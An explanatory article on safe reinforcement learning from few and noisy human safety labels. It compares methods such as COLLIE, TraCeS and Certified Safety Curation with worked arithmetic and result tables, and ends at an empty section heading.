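# How Few and How Noisy Human Safety Labels Can Be in Reinforcement Learning

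## How does a person tell a learning agent what is unsafe?

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, a program called the agent learns to act by trial and error. It receives a numerical reward for progress on its task and, over many attempts, learns to favour actions that earn more. A reward for speed or distance usually doesn't measure safety, so an agent can learn to do damage while earning a high score. One remedy is to show a person samples of the agent's behaviour and have them mark each one safe or unsafe. An algorithm then uses these safety labels to infer which behaviour the person would accept. Labelling costs money and people's attention slips, so in practice the labels are few and some are wrong. The following sections cover how few labels, and how many wrong ones, an agent can learn from and still be safe.

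### The learning problem

*COLLIE* (Luan, Mu and colleagues, 2026) trained a simulated four-legged robot on a flat floor with four round holes in it. One hole has a radius of 12 units, and its centre lies 20 units from the middle of the floor. The robot's state is a list of numbers describing its situation, such as its position and the angles of its joints. An action is what the robot does next, here a set of forces at the joints. The policy is the rule, usually a neural network, that picks an action in each state, and training adjusts that rule. A trajectory is one full run, with all its states and actions in order, and lasts 200 steps in this experiment. A segment is a short stretch of a trajectory.

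To keep safety apart from the task, researchers add a second number beside the reward. A cost function gives unsafe states or actions a penalty: in the simplest version, 1 for every step the robot spends inside the hole and 0 for every step outside it. The agent's problem is then to earn as much reward as it can while its total cost stays under a limit. Low, Gong and Kumar (2026), in *TraCeS*, write this constrained problem in the standard form:

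maximise E[ Σ γᵗ R(sₜ, aₜ) ]  subject to  E[ Σ γᵗ C(sₜ, aₜ) ] ≤ b

Here sₜ and aₜ are the state and action at step t, R is the reward, C is the cost, and b is the limit. The discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later steps count for less when it is below 1. E is the average over the trajectories the policy produces.

Because the constraint limits only the average cost, a policy can meet it despite many unsafe steps in some runs. In the benchmark tasks of Low and colleagues, the cost of a step is 0 or 1 and the limit b is 25, so (ignoring the discount) a policy may average 25 unsafe steps per run. In a task of 1,000 steps, a policy with no unsafe steps in nine runs out of ten and 250 in the tenth still meets the limit. Every unsafe step breaks the constraint only when b is zero.

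A designer could instead drop the constraint and subtract a penalty from the reward, but would then have to decide in advance how many seconds of travel one collision is worth. Keeping the constraint avoids that decision but still requires a cost function, which often nobody can write down.

Driving is the usual example. Chirra, Varakantham and Paruchuri (2024), in *Safety through feedback in Constrained RL*, point out that the reward for a self-driving car is easy to define because it can be based on travel time. A cost function for the same car would have to penalise every dangerous manoeuvre, including aggressive lane changes and risky overtakes, and account for all the nearby vehicles and pedestrians. Even if someone managed to write it, it would take a lot of computation to run in a detailed simulator. Low and colleagues add a case where the relevant quantity is easy to measure but doesn't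 show whether the driving is safe. A car may have to leave its lane briefly to avoid a pothole or an animal. A sensor can record the time spent outside the lane, but the same two seconds may be sensible at low speed in front of an obstacle and reckless on a clear road at high speed or in bad weather, so no fixed penalty per second fits both cases.

A person who watches the two drives can still judge whether each one was acceptable. Labels are useful because they replace a formula that nobody has with judgements that most drivers could give. Some hazards don't need labels. *A Human-Centered Safe Robot Reinforcement Learning Framework with Interactive Behaviors* (Gu, Kshirsagar and colleagues, 2023) notes that software can detect a collision or a broken robot arm by itself. But people have to provide the training signal for questions such as whether a car should cut into a queue to save time.

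### Forms of feedback

A person can give the most precise feedback by labelling individual states, for example by marking a robot's particular position and posture as unsafe. This is also the most laborious method, because someone has to judge the behaviour frame by frame. Chirra and colleagues therefore collect labels over longer stretches. Their evaluator watches the entire trajectory, then marks consecutive segments of a fixed length as safe or unsafe. They use these two labels instead of numerical scores because people find scores harder to give and give them less consistently.

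How long a segment can be depends on the task. In the driving simulator that Chirra and colleagues used, an untrained policy was so dangerous that an evaluator would have had to mark every long segment unsafe, and an algorithm can infer nothing from labels that are all the same. They therefore shortened the segments there to a single step. They did the same in tasks with small obstacles that the robot touches only briefly. In their remaining tasks, one label covered the whole episode.

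Labeling a whole trajectory takes the least effort from the person but leaves the most to infer, because a rejected run may contain hundreds of harmless steps. Low and colleagues use these accept-or-reject labels and allow for checkpoints along the way. If a run was acceptable at step 20 but not at step 40, the violation happened somewhere between steps 21 and 40. This inference depends on their explicit assumption that no later action can undo a violation.

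A person can also compare two clips and pick the better one. The usual model, which *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Preference-based Constraint Inference* (2026) applies to costs, sets the probability that a person prefers trajectory 1 to trajectory 2 at σ(C₂ − C₁), where C₁ and C₂ are the total costs of the two trajectories and σ is a function that maps any number to the range from 0 to 1. Adding 100 to every trajectory's cost changes none of the predicted preferences, so comparisons alone can rank behaviour but can't fix the point at which it becomes unsafe. Even if both clips pass through the hole, the person still picks one as better. This is a good reason to collect a safe-or-unsafe label alongside the comparisons, as several methods do; *Offline Safe Policy Optimization From Heterogeneous Feedback* (2025) pairs the two for each segment.

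People also struggle to compare clips that look alike, so Luan and colleagues ask them to rate one segment at a time. When people pick the clip they like better, they may be weighing speed against danger. Most methods require people, or the data, to separate judgements of speed from judgements of danger, but *Implicit Safety Alignment from Crowd Preferences* (2026) addresses preferences that each mix several aims in unknown proportions.

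People make all of these judgements after the event. Chirra and colleagues point out that the agent may have to act in real time, so the person gives feedback between rounds of training. This delay does no harm in a simulator, but it can on a real robot, because an agent that learns purely by trial and error cannot avoid a destructive action until it has tried that action or a similar one. The person can instead watch live and step in. An intervention prevents the accident and also marks when the behaviour became unacceptable. Gu and colleagues consider the human labour this would take in complex real-world applications prohibitive, though a model trained on past interventions can take over some of the watching.

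People can also demonstrate safe behaviour, and the algorithm infers the constraint from what they avoid. This requires a demonstrator who can do the task with the robot's body or a similar one, which is not always possible.

### What an unsafe segment contains

A label on a segment needs a rule for mixed cases, and the common one is strict: a segment is unsafe if it contains any unsafe state. Suppose the robot walks for 20 steps and on one of them its position falls just inside the hole. The whole segment is unsafe. Chirra and colleagues chose this rule for consistency, since they expected people to disagree more, with one another and with themselves, if the answer depended on counting unsafe steps or on a general impression. Luan and colleagues follow it as well, on the ground that people who care about safety dislike even a brief entry into a hazard. (Their labels have three grades, bad,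 neutral and good. A neutral or a good segment counts as safe here.)

Low and colleagues instead build their benchmark labels from a running total, so a trajectory can include several unsafe steps and still pass, as long as the total stays below the limit. The same brief slip over the rim would be unsafe under one rule and acceptable under the other, so label counts from the two kinds of experiment are not quite comparable.

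Under this strict rule, safe states can end up labelled unsafe. Many algorithms need a label for each state, and the simplest way to get one is to copy the segment's label onto every state in it. In the 20-step example, this adds 19 states on solid floor to the training data as unsafe. Unsafe states are never labelled safe as long as the labeller follows the rule, because a segment containing an unsafe state never gets a safe label. Chirra and colleagues accept the mislabelled safe states in order to ask for fewer judgements. They expect more data or shorter segments to reduce these errors, though only labelling states individually is certain to remove them.

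### Few labels and wrong labels

In the running example, the safety boundary is the rim of the hole, a circle of radius 12. A robot that moves straight towards the hole from the middle of the floor reaches the rim after 8 units. A labeller who marks the state at 8.5 units as safe has missed a hazard, and one who marks the state at 7.5 units as unsafe has raised a false alarm.

If the labels miss hazards, the algorithm may treat a hole as smaller than it is and let the robot walk in. False alarms shrink the area the robot can use. The four holes on this floor form a ring around the centre, with gaps of about 4.3 units between neighbouring holes. False alarms that reached a little more than 2 units beyond every rim would close all four gaps, and a robot that obeyed them would never leave the centre.

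The boundary between safe and unsafe states can depend on things other than location. For a simulated two-legged runner, Luan and colleagues define a state as unsafe when the body has tipped more than 90 degrees from level, so the boundary is an angle. In the driving example, it would depend on speed, distance, weather and many other factors at once, and no one could draw it.

With too few labels, parts of the boundary have no labelled case nearby. For the robot among the holes, Luan and colleagues allow 40 labelled segments of 20 steps each. That is 800 labelled states in a training run of about 16 million steps, or about one for every 20,000 states the robot passes through. Such an allowance is called a label budget, and it is hard to interpret without its unit. Low and colleagues count labelled trajectories, but in their longest tasks the labeller gives a verdict every 20 steps, so one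 trajectory of 1,000 steps can include 50 verdicts.

Wrong labels are a separate problem, and more labelling does not always solve it. Gu and colleagues observed in 2023 that methods for safe robot learning often neglected the possibility that people misstate safety signals. The harm an error does depends on where it occurs and in which direction, and four kinds recur in the research. Uniform noise is equally likely everywhere and in both directions, as when a labeller occasionally presses the wrong key. One-sided noise runs in only one direction, like the false alarms that come from copying a segment's unsafe label onto its safe states. Boundary noise occurs only close to the safety boundary, where a person who can easily judge the middle of the hole has to guess about its rim. A systematic error recurs whenever a given kind of case comes up, so a labeller who believes that the hole has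 a radius of 10 will label every state between 10 and 12 as safe, no matter how many they judge.

Most experiments on these questions involve no human labellers. For their main results, Luan and colleagues use what they call an oracle teacher, a program that checks the robot's state against the known rule for the task and returns the label. Chirra and colleagues use a script that reads the simulator's true cost function, and Low and colleagues also derive their labels from the true cost, which they hide from the learning algorithm. The reasons are practical, since a research group is unlikely to pay people to watch as many trajectories as these experiments can require. On eight of their twelve tasks, the method of Low and colleagues used on average between roughly 2,700 and 5,800 labelled trajectories per training run, and they repeated each task eight times with different random seeds.

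A simulated labeller also makes an experiment repeatable and lets researchers add errors of a chosen kind and amount, though real people may err in other ways. The program has the exact position of the hole's rim and is unaffected by fatigue, so the only wrong labels are those the researchers add deliberately and those the segment rule creates.

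## How can a few labels mark out a whole safety boundary?

A person labels only a tiny share of the states a robot passes through, so the algorithm has to infer whether the others are safe. It gives each unlabelled state the same label as the labelled states close to it. This works only if the states it treats as close to each other are either all safe or all unsafe.

The simplest measure of closeness, Euclidean (straight-line) distance, often fails that condition. Each state is a list of numbers, and two states count as close when their lists nearly match. But Luan and colleagues point out that a robot can stand upright or lie fallen at the same spot on the floor, and the two lists may differ only in the joint angles or the body's orientation. A safe label on the standing robot would then spread to the fallen one.

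### Training a classifier on the labels

One solution is to train a classifier, a neural network that estimates the probability that a person would call a state safe. Training adjusts the network until its outputs match the labels, and the algorithm then applies it to unlabelled states. Chirra and colleagues, for example, use a classifier in place of the missing cost function.

DoDont, the method introduced in *Do's and Don'ts* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2024), uses only about four videos of wanted behaviour and four of unwanted behaviour. It cuts each video into pairs of consecutive states, gives each pair its video's label, and trains a network to distinguish wanted pairs from unwanted ones. The method then multiplies an exploration reward by the network's output. When the wanted videos showed a four-legged robot running and the unwanted ones showed random movement, the robot learned to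 run upright. Without the videos, the same exploration method mostly produced rolling.

Hussonnois, Karimpanal and Rana (2026), in *Leveraging Human Feedback for Semantically-Relevant Skill Discovery*, ask people to assign each segment a category such as "running" or "irrelevant". Their network scores each step for every category and adds up the scores over the segment, so one segment label trains the scores for all its steps. *SafeMIL* (2025) uses a few unsafe trajectories and a large unlabelled collection to learn a cost function that predicts which steps are risky. Yang and Sibai (2025), in *Learning Neural Control Barrier Functions from Expert Demonstrations using Inverse Constraint Learning*, train a classifier on expert demonstrations, then use it to label new simulated trajectories for a second network, so any mistake the classifier makes becomes a wrong label in the second network's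 training data.

The main objection to classifiers is overfitting. A large network can fit 800 labels in many ways that classify the unlabelled states in between differently, and the labels don't determine which is right. Luan and colleagues give this as their reason for avoiding a trained classifier when labels are sparse and come from the agent's unskilled early behaviour.

The problem is more serious in some tasks than in others. *Certified Safety Curation* (2026) trained a classifier on 200 labelled trajectories of about 1,000 steps each, and used it to pick safe runs out of recorded data for a policy to imitate. Copying each trajectory's label onto every step gave roughly 200,000 labelled states. When the classifier was trained on only 1% of those states, the share of unsafe runs among those it selected rose only from 0.29 to 0.35, and the number of tasks with a safe policy fell from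 11 to 10 out of 15. The paper's explanation is that safety in these environments depends on a few features that cleanly separate safe from unsafe runs. But the test kept all 200 trajectory labels, so it shows that a classifier can work with few states from each labelled trajectory, not that it can work with few labelled trajectories.

### A map made from unlabelled experience

COLLIE, the method of Luan and colleagues, uses the millions of states that nobody labels. The record of which states follow which is enough to measure how close states are to each other before asking a person for any labels.

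The measure comes from skill discovery, in which an agent learns a range of behaviours without any task reward. COLLIE uses the version that Park, Rybkin and Levine (2023), in *METRA*, developed. A neural network φ turns each state into a point in a small space, called the latent space. At the start of each run the algorithm draws a random direction z in that space, and the policy receives z as an extra input. For a step from state s to state s′, the agent earns

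r = (φ(s′) − φ(s)) · z

which is the distance its point has moved in the direction z. The policy therefore learns to travel as far as it can in whichever direction it receives, and each direction becomes a skill, such as walking north-east.

Without a limit, φ could earn unlimited reward by stretching the space. METRA therefore requires consecutive states to stay close:

‖φ(s′) − φ(s)‖ ≤ 1

So if the robot needs at least n steps to get from one state to another, the points for those states can be at most n apart. Park and colleagues call this minimum number of steps the temporal distance. It still makes sense when the state is a camera image, where Euclidean distance between pixels means little.

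Luan and colleagues also assume that consecutive states usually have the same safety status. For example, a robot on solid floor is nearly always still on solid floor one step later. If so, a space that keeps consecutive states close together should also keep safe states near safe ones and unsafe states near unsafe ones. They call a space semantically coherent if, for every ε > 0, there is a distance δ > 0 such that any two states within δ of each other have the same label with probability at least 1 − ε.

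Building a space with this property directly is hard, so the method limits the distance between consecutive states as an incomplete substitute. This limit keeps neighbouring states close together but does not push safe states away from unsafe ones. Only the reward for travelling spreads states out, and it depends on how far the robot can go, whether or not the journey is safe.

### From three distances to one weight

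Once a person has labelled some segments, COLLIE sorts their states into bad, neutral and good. For any other state it measures the latent distance to the nearest member of each group, d₀, d₁ and d₂. A softmax, a formula that turns a list of numbers into shares adding up to 1, converts these distances into three shares:

pₖ = exp(−dₖ) / [exp(−d₀) + exp(−d₁) + exp(−d₂)]

The smallest distance gets the largest share. The weight of the state is then

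w(s) = 0·p₀ + 1·p₁ + 2·p₂

Suppose a state lies 0.5 from the nearest bad label, 2 from the nearest neutral one and 3 from the nearest good one. The exponentials are about 0.61, 0.14 and 0.05, so the shares are about 0.77, 0.17 and 0.06, and w is about 0.30. Swapping the bad and good distances raises w to about 1.70. The method trains no network on the labels, so there is no classifier to overfit.

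COLLIE then multiplies the exploration reward by this weight:

r = w(s) (φ(s′) − φ(s)) · z

A step from the example state earns 30 per cent of the reward it would earn at a weight of 1, so the policy shifts towards routes through better-rated states.

Luan and colleagues got better results on the floor with four holes when they multiplied the reward by w than when they added w to it. They score a set of skills by its safe state coverage. To calculate this, they divide the floor into cells one unit square and count the distinct safe cells the robot visits, minus the distinct unsafe ones. The score was 1149 with multiplication and 354 with addition. A likely reason is that with addition, the robot still gets the full reward for travelling, even when its route goes straight across a hole.

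The labels come in batches of five, the first after 2,000 of the 10,000 training rounds and the rest at intervals of 1,000 rounds. Until the first batch arrives, the robot explores the holes without guidance. Because w changes with every batch, including it in the limit on consecutive states would reshape the latent space each time, so Luan and colleagues leave it out. Their derivation of the multiplied reward assumes that w is nearly equal at consecutive states. This assumption is least accurate at the rim of a hole, where w should change fastest.

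Another weakness of the formula is that it uses only the differences between the three distances. A state at distances 10.5, 12 and 13 also gets a weight of 0.30, although it is far from every label. The weight therefore doesn't show when it is based only on distant labels, and the algorithm can treat a hole with no labelled states as ordinary floor. This is why COLLIE requests labels for behaviour unlike any already labelled.

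A low weight also only discourages unsafe steps; it does not rule them out. COLLIE does not limit total cost as the constrained problem does, and a step through a hole still earns some reward as long as w is above zero. For comparison, Luan and colleagues ran their method with a hand-designed weight that served as ideal guidance. Among the four holes, 98.9 per cent of the cells the robot visited were safe. In a task with a simulated car among randomly placed hazards, the figure was 37 per cent, so perfect knowledge of the boundary would not have made that agent safe.

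### Does the learned distance help?

Luan and colleagues tested the latent space by replacing temporal distance with Euclidean distance between raw states. Safe state coverage fell from 1333 to 658 on Ant North, where the four-legged robot must stay in a northern wedge of the floor. It fell from 216 to 104 on HalfCheetah Not-Flip, where the two-legged runner must not tip past 90 degrees.

These drops overstate how much the labels benefit from the better distance, because changing the distance also changed how the robot explores. Without labels, METRA scores 187 on the flipping task, while LSD, an older skill-discovery method that uses Euclidean distance, scores 71. That gap of 116 is about as large as the drop of 112 in the test, so weaker exploration alone could account for the whole drop. The labels add little on this task, raising METRA's score only from 187 to 216.

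Ant North is better evidence, because both unlabelled methods score below −1000 there, and the labels clearly account for most of the improvement. But the five runs with Euclidean distance varied widely (standard deviation 433), and poorer exploration would also have lowered their scores. A cleaner experiment would let the robot explore with METRA's distance and use Euclidean distance only to compute w.

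### COLLIE against a trained classifier

Luan and colleagues also compared COLLIE with DoDont*, which they adapted from DoDont for a setting without prepared videos. At regular intervals they drew two trajectories from the robot's past runs, added them to the training set and updated the classifier. The table gives the mean and standard deviation of safe state coverage over five runs. It also gives the safe state ratio, the share of visited cells that are safe.

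| Task | Coverage, COLLIE | Coverage, DoDont* | Safe ratio, COLLIE | Safe ratio, DoDont* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant North | 1333 ± 129 | 1307 ± 188 | 96.9% | 93.4% |
| Ant Range | 362 ± 95 | −428 ± 224 | 80.9% | 36.7% |
| Ant Hole | 1149 ± 127 | 1132 ± 171 | 90.6% | 83.2% |
| HalfCheetah Right | 102 ± 4 | 83 ± 10 | 98.7% | 86.7% |
| Quadruped North | 128 ± 45 | 115 ± 42 | 87.6% | 76.0% |
| Humanoid Hole | 81 ± 25 | 76 ± 14 | 90.5% | 84.2% |

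The classifier does about as well as COLLIE on Ant North. Their coverage is also too similar to say which is better on Ant Hole and on the last two tasks, where the agent works from camera images and COLLIE receives 100 labels instead of 40. They differ clearly on HalfCheetah Right, where the runner must stay on one side of its starting point, and most on Ant Range, where the robot must stay inside a circle of radius 20.

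Methods with similar coverage can differ in safety, because extra safe cells offset unsafe ones in the coverage score. On Ant Hole, COLLIE and DoDont* have nearly the same coverage, but the averages imply that COLLIE's robot entered roughly 130 unsafe cells and DoDont*'s roughly 290. METRA, which uses no labels, has a higher coverage score than either on this task, 1179, but visits around 600 unsafe cells. COLLIE has the highest safe ratio on all six tasks, though its lead is narrow on some.

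It is hard to tell how much of that lead comes from avoiding a classifier, because the two methods also received different feedback. COLLIE received labels for short segments it had chosen, while DoDont* received whole trajectories. This difference could matter a great deal on Ant Range. An exploring robot readily walks out of a circle of that size, so few trajectories would count as safe if each got a single label, as each video does in the original DoDont. The experiment shows that COLLIE's whole procedure beats this version of DoDont on some tasks, but isolating the classifier's effect would require giving both methods the same labelled segments.

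### The error bound

Luan and colleagues support their weight with a proof. The largest of the three shares always belongs to the group with the closest labelled state. If the algorithm had to name a single category for each state, it would therefore copy the label of the nearest one, which is the standard nearest-neighbour classifier. For this classifier they derive

P(error) ≤ 2P* − (3/2)(P*)²

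P* is the Bayes error rate, the error rate of an ideal guesser who knows the exact probability of each label in each state. It is above zero only when the correct label is uncertain in some states.

The proof follows Cover and Hart's 1967 analysis of nearest neighbours. Suppose a state is neutral with probability 0.9, bad with 0.05 and good with 0.05. The ideal guesser always answers "neutral" and is wrong 10 per cent of the time. With unlimited labels, there is a labelled state arbitrarily close to this one, with practically the same three probabilities. Its label and the true answer are independent draws from those probabilities, so they agree with probability 0.9² + 0.05² + 0.05² = 0.815. The nearest-neighbour error is therefore 18.5 per cent, which is what the formula gives for P* = 0.1. The bound also covers other cases because, for a given P*, the error is largest when the two less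 likely labels are equally probable.

This result is sound, but it applies only as the number of labels in every category grows without limit, and 40 labels is far from that. In the experiments, a fixed rule decides whether a state is bad, so P* is zero and the bound guarantees no errors in that limit. With few labels, the inferred boundary falls halfway between the nearest labels on either side, wherever they happen to be.

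This example uses the same hole of radius 12 and assumes that latent distance matches distance on the floor. If the bad label nearest the rim lies 7 units from the hole's centre and the nearest neutral label lies 15 units from it, the inferred rim is at 11, and a strip one unit wide inside the hole is wrongly classified as neutral. If the labels lie at 11 and 19, the inferred rim is at 15, and false alarms extend 3 units beyond the real rim.

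The proof also assumes that the labelled states are independent random draws. COLLIE picks segments that differ from the ones it already has, which is sensible with a small budget but breaks this assumption. The 20 states within a segment are also consecutive, so 800 labelled states contain much less information than 800 independent ones.

The assumption that matters most for human feedback is that each label is drawn from the same probabilities as the truth. The segment rule already violates this by creating false alarms, and a systematic error violates it completely. More labels from the person who believes that the hole has a radius of 10 only make the algorithm reproduce the mistake more closely. Its error rate between radii 10 and 12 approaches 100 per cent, while the formula still gives zero.

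### When close states differ in safety

Even unlimited correct labels couldn't separate a safe state from an unsafe one if φ mapped both to the same point. Park and colleagues expect their map to lose information this way. With few dimensions, it keeps the differences that take the robot longest to travel across, such as its position on the floor, and may leave out some leg poses. That works for a hole in the floor, but a hazard that depends on posture may not show up in the map. *Latent Safety Filters* (2026) raises the same concern about learned representations in general, because common training methods don't necessarily preserve the information that safety depends on.

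The assumption that consecutive states share a status also fails at the safety boundary. When the robot enters a hole, one state is safe and the next is unsafe, yet the method keeps them within a distance of 1. Irreversible damage makes this worse. A robot may fall off a ledge in one step and have no way back, but distance in the latent space is the same in both directions, so the shorter trip sets the limit. Park and colleagues acknowledge that this could be too restrictive in such environments and suggest using a distance that differs by direction.

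In other cases, the latent space lacks the information needed to tell safe states from unsafe ones. Kim, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025), in *How Well Do Latent World Models Understand Partially Observable Safety Constraints?*, had a robot arm hold a pan of wax over a hotplate and lift it before the wax passed 72°C. They built one latent space from ordinary colour images and another from colour and infrared images, using 180 recorded trajectories with automatic safe and unsafe labels. In 20 trials, the arm always lifted the pan in time with infrared but failed 85 per cent of the time with colour images alone.

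A simple classifier on the colour images reached 87 per cent accuracy but only 63 per cent balanced accuracy, which gives safe and unsafe cases equal weight, so the first figure alone could have misled a designer. The researchers estimated that the colour images removed about 22 per cent of the uncertainty about the safety label and the infrared images about 80 per cent. More labels on the colour images could not have supplied the missing temperature information. Adding infrared data during training improved safety even when the arm had only colour images in use, but it also made the arm more cautious.

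People can also use labels to correct the distance itself. In *AnySafe*, by Agrawal, Seo and colleagues (2025), a user marks what a robot must avoid with a single image, and the robot stays away from states whose latent points resemble the image's. They found that the original latent space was often not informative enough for this and didn't match users' sense of similarity, so they trained an additional mapping with supervision to make similarity reflect the features relevant to failure. They then used a separate set of labelled pairs to decide how similar a state must be to count as unsafe. Which states the robot avoids therefore depends on these earlier labels as well as the user's image.

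## How much does safety suffer when labels are removed?

Label budgets in these experiments run from a few dozen to several thousand, but a small budget can still provide a lot of supervision. One label may cover a single state, a segment of 20 steps or a run of 1,000, and some methods start with more information than others about what is unsafe. The clearest evidence comes from experiments that remove labels and change nothing else. When Luan and colleagues cut their labelled segments from 40 to 10, their results became worse and much less reliable. *Certified Safety Curation* reduced its labelled trajectories from 400 to 50 with only slightly worse results.

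### What one label covers

*Certified Safety Curation* contains two methods with different budgets, called the comparison filter and the labels-only filter here. Both score recorded trajectories for safety, keep the best-scoring ones and train a policy to imitate them. The comparison filter, the main method, learns its scores from 1,000 comparisons between pairs of 30-step clips and uses 200 labelled trajectories to decide how many recorded trajectories to keep and to check the result. The labels-only filter is the classifier described earlier, which learns from the labelled trajectories alone. In both, a label records whether a trajectory's total cost exceeded the limit. The table compares their budgets with those of COLLIE and of TraCeS, the method of Low and colleagues.

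| Method | Label budget | One label covers | Labelled states | Other information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COLLIE, numerical states | 40 segments | 20 steps | 800 | About 16 million unlabelled steps |
| COLLIE, camera images | 100 segments | 20 steps | 2,000 | About 8 million unlabelled steps |
| TraCeS | Roughly 2,700 to 5,800 trajectories on eight of twelve tasks | A trajectory, or the part of it up to a checkpoint | Up to 1,000 per trajectory | New trajectories throughout training |
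| Comparison filter | 200 trajectories | About 1,000 steps | About 200,000 | 1,000 clip comparisons, recorded trajectories |
| Labels-only filter | 50 to 400 trajectories | About 1,000 steps | About 50,000 to 400,000 | Recorded trajectories |

COLLIE reports 100 labels for camera tasks, but its published settings allow at most 25. They list batches of five labels every 1,000 training rounds, and the camera tasks last 5,000 rounds. Either the batches were larger on these tasks or the robot received fewer labels than the paper states.

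The number of labelled states poorly predicts how much an algorithm can learn. Luan and colleagues lengthened their segments from 20 steps to 40 and then 60, which triples the number of labelled states if there are still 40 segments. Safe state coverage barely changed on Ant North (1333, 1325 and 1328), and on Ant Range it went from 362 to 309 and 347, well within the variation between runs. Neighbouring states in a segment are so alike that extra ones add little. Longer segments also mean the strict labelling rule marks more safe states as unsafe, which may have cancelled a small gain. The labels-only filter performed almost as well when trained on only 1 per cent of its labelled states.

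The number of verdicts can also overstate how much information the labels contain. A yes-or-no answer carries at most one bit, however long the clip. The longest TraCeS tasks have 50 verdicts per trajectory, but Low and colleagues treat a violation as permanent, so every verdict after the first "violated" must also be "violated". The 50 verdicts can therefore form only 51 patterns, one for each checkpoint where the first "violated" could appear and one for a run with no violation. The whole set of verdicts carries at most 5.7 bits, less than six yes-or-no answers about unrelated trajectories could provide.

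### Why some methods need thousands of labels

TraCeS has to work out which steps caused a rejection when the label covers the whole run. Its network gives each step a factor between 0 and 1, and the product of the factors is the predicted probability that the trajectory has not violated the constraint:

P(no violation) = p₁ × p₂ × … × p_T

A factor near 1 means the step added little risk, and a low factor means the step is a likely cause. Training adjusts the factors until their products match the labels.

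One label isn't enough to determine the factor for each step. Suppose a labeller rejects a run of 1,000 steps. The network can give every step a factor of 0.995, or it can give one step a factor of 0.0067 and all the others 1. Both products are about 0.0067, so both fit the label equally well, although the first spreads the blame over the whole run and the second assigns it to one step. Choosing between them requires labels on other runs. If a kind of step also appears often in accepted runs, its factor should be close to 1. With few labels, a harmless step may happen to appear only in rejected runs and be wrongly given a low factor.

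The labels also go out of date. Low and colleagues require the policy to produce acceptable trajectories at least 90 per cent of the time, as estimated by their network. Their derivation holds only if the network is accurate on the current policy's trajectories. The policy behaves in new ways as it improves, so someone has to keep labelling. The two filters don't need continued labelling because they learn from a fixed set of recordings.

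Prior knowledge accounts for some of the remaining difference. TraCeS is given neither the cost function nor the limit on total cost. Low and colleagues say that Chirra and colleagues' method also learns a cost from feedback, but must be given the limit and the number of constraints in advance. They report that TraCeS needs far fewer labels than a competing method given equally little information, so the thousands of labels it uses are an improvement on a harder version of the problem.

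The comparison filter relies on more information than its 200 labels. Its clips come from trajectories in the lowest and highest quarters of the recorded data, ranked by true cost. A simulator can supply that ranking without extra work, but a person without a cost function would first need some way to sort the recordings roughly by danger. *Certified Safety Curation* doesn't include that work in its count of 200 labels.

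A larger label budget doesn't reliably go with a safer policy. *Certified Safety Curation* tested three established methods that use a cost for every step of the data. They stayed within the limit on five, four and two of its fifteen tasks, while the comparison filter did so on twelve. The size of the labelled unit mattered even when every label was correct. Imitating all the truly safe trajectories gave safe policies on twelve tasks, but imitating all the truly safe segments gave them on only two. According to the paper, this is because avoiding a hazard often takes many consecutive steps, and cutting trajectories into segments breaks up those manoeuvres.

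### From 40 segments to 10

Luan and colleagues reduced COLLIE's label budget on two tasks, with five runs at each setting. The last row of the table gives their results for METRA, the exploration method COLLIE builds on, to show what the robot does without any labels.

| Labelled segments | Coverage, Ant North | Coverage, Ant Hole |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | 1333 ± 129 | 1149 ± 127 |
| 20 | 1036 ± 592 | 830 ± 244 |
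| 10 | 801 ± 654 | 766 ± 220 |
| 0 (METRA) | −1426 ± 756 | 1179 ± 147 |

The COLLIE paper concludes that the method still follows human intent with only 10 or 20 labels. The averages on Ant North partly support this. Going from no labels to 40 raises coverage by about 2,760, and the first 10 labels provide about 2,230 of that, or four-fifths. The task makes this easier because its safety boundary is only two straight lines that meet at the robot's starting point, so a few labels are enough to show that north is good and every other direction is bad.

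The averages don't show how often a run goes wrong. With 10 labels, mean coverage is 801, which is 40 per cent lower than with 40 labels, and the standard deviation is 654, which is five times as large. With ideal guidance, the mean is 1,381 and the standard deviation is 150. Unless one of the five 10-label runs scored more than one standard deviation above that ideal mean, or about 1,530, at least one must have scored below 350. The same calculation for 20 labels puts at least one run below 500. Someone who trains a robot once gets a single run, so the risk of a bad run matters more than the drop in the mean.

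Five runs are also too few to measure the drop in the mean on Ant North precisely. The difference between 40 and 10 labels is 532, with a standard error of about 300, so it could be due to chance. The wider spread is much less likely to be due to chance. On Ant Hole, the drop in the mean stands out instead, at 383 points, more than three times its standard error. The results for 20 and 10 labels on that task are too close to tell apart.

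Reducing the label budget may also have changed when the robot received labels. If COLLIE still got five labels every 1,000 rounds from round 2,000 on, a budget of 20 ran out at round 5,000. A budget of 10 ran out at round 3,000, leaving 7,000 rounds without new labels. The missing labels would then be those on the robot's later, more skilled behaviour. Spreading 10 labels over the whole period might work better or worse, but it would better isolate the effect of the number of labels.

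### When no labels score best

On Ant Hole, the robot with no labels has the highest coverage in the table. Coverage was lower with 10 or 20 labels, probably because they made the robot too cautious in some places. With few labels, the inferred edge of a hole can lie well out on solid floor, so the robot avoids safe floor along with the hole. METRA, which uses no labels, explores everything, and coverage counts every safe cell it finds.

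COLLIE with 40 labels ranks above METRA on the safe state ratio, with 90.6 per cent of the cells it visits being safe against 74.7 per cent for METRA. METRA still has the higher coverage score because, although it enters about 470 more unsafe cells than COLLIE, it also enters about 500 more safe ones. If each unsafe cell subtracted 1.1 points instead of 1, COLLIE would score higher on coverage too. Few people would accept one new patch of floor in exchange for one fall into a hole, so the ratio is the better measure of safety here.

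Luan and colleagues give no safe state ratio for the runs with 10 and 20 labels, and it can't be worked out from the coverage score. A score of 830 would result from about 100 unsafe cells if the ratio had stayed at 90.6 per cent, but from more than 400 if it had fallen to METRA's level. The experiment therefore shows that net coverage falls when labels are scarce, but not how often the robot enters the holes.

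Luan and colleagues also tested the skills with a heavier penalty, in a movement task that gave the robot 1 point per step plus a bonus for speed and took away 20 points for entering a hole. Skills drawn at random scored 651 on average for COLLIE, which had the full 40 labels, and 224 for METRA, which had none, but the standard deviations were 637 and 555, so the gap is uncertain. The best skill in each set scored almost the same, 1252 for COLLIE and 1193 for METRA. Exploring without labels therefore produced at least one good skill, and the main benefit of the labels was that fewer of the other skills were bad. Someone who can test every skill afterwards could manage with fewer labels, but would need a way to recognise a fall into a hole, which is the information the labels provide.

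Labels also made a large difference on Ant Range, where the robot must stay inside a circle. METRA scored −1247 and COLLIE scored 362. Luan and colleagues didn't repeat the experiment with fewer labels on Ant Range or the camera tasks.

### From 400 trajectories to 50

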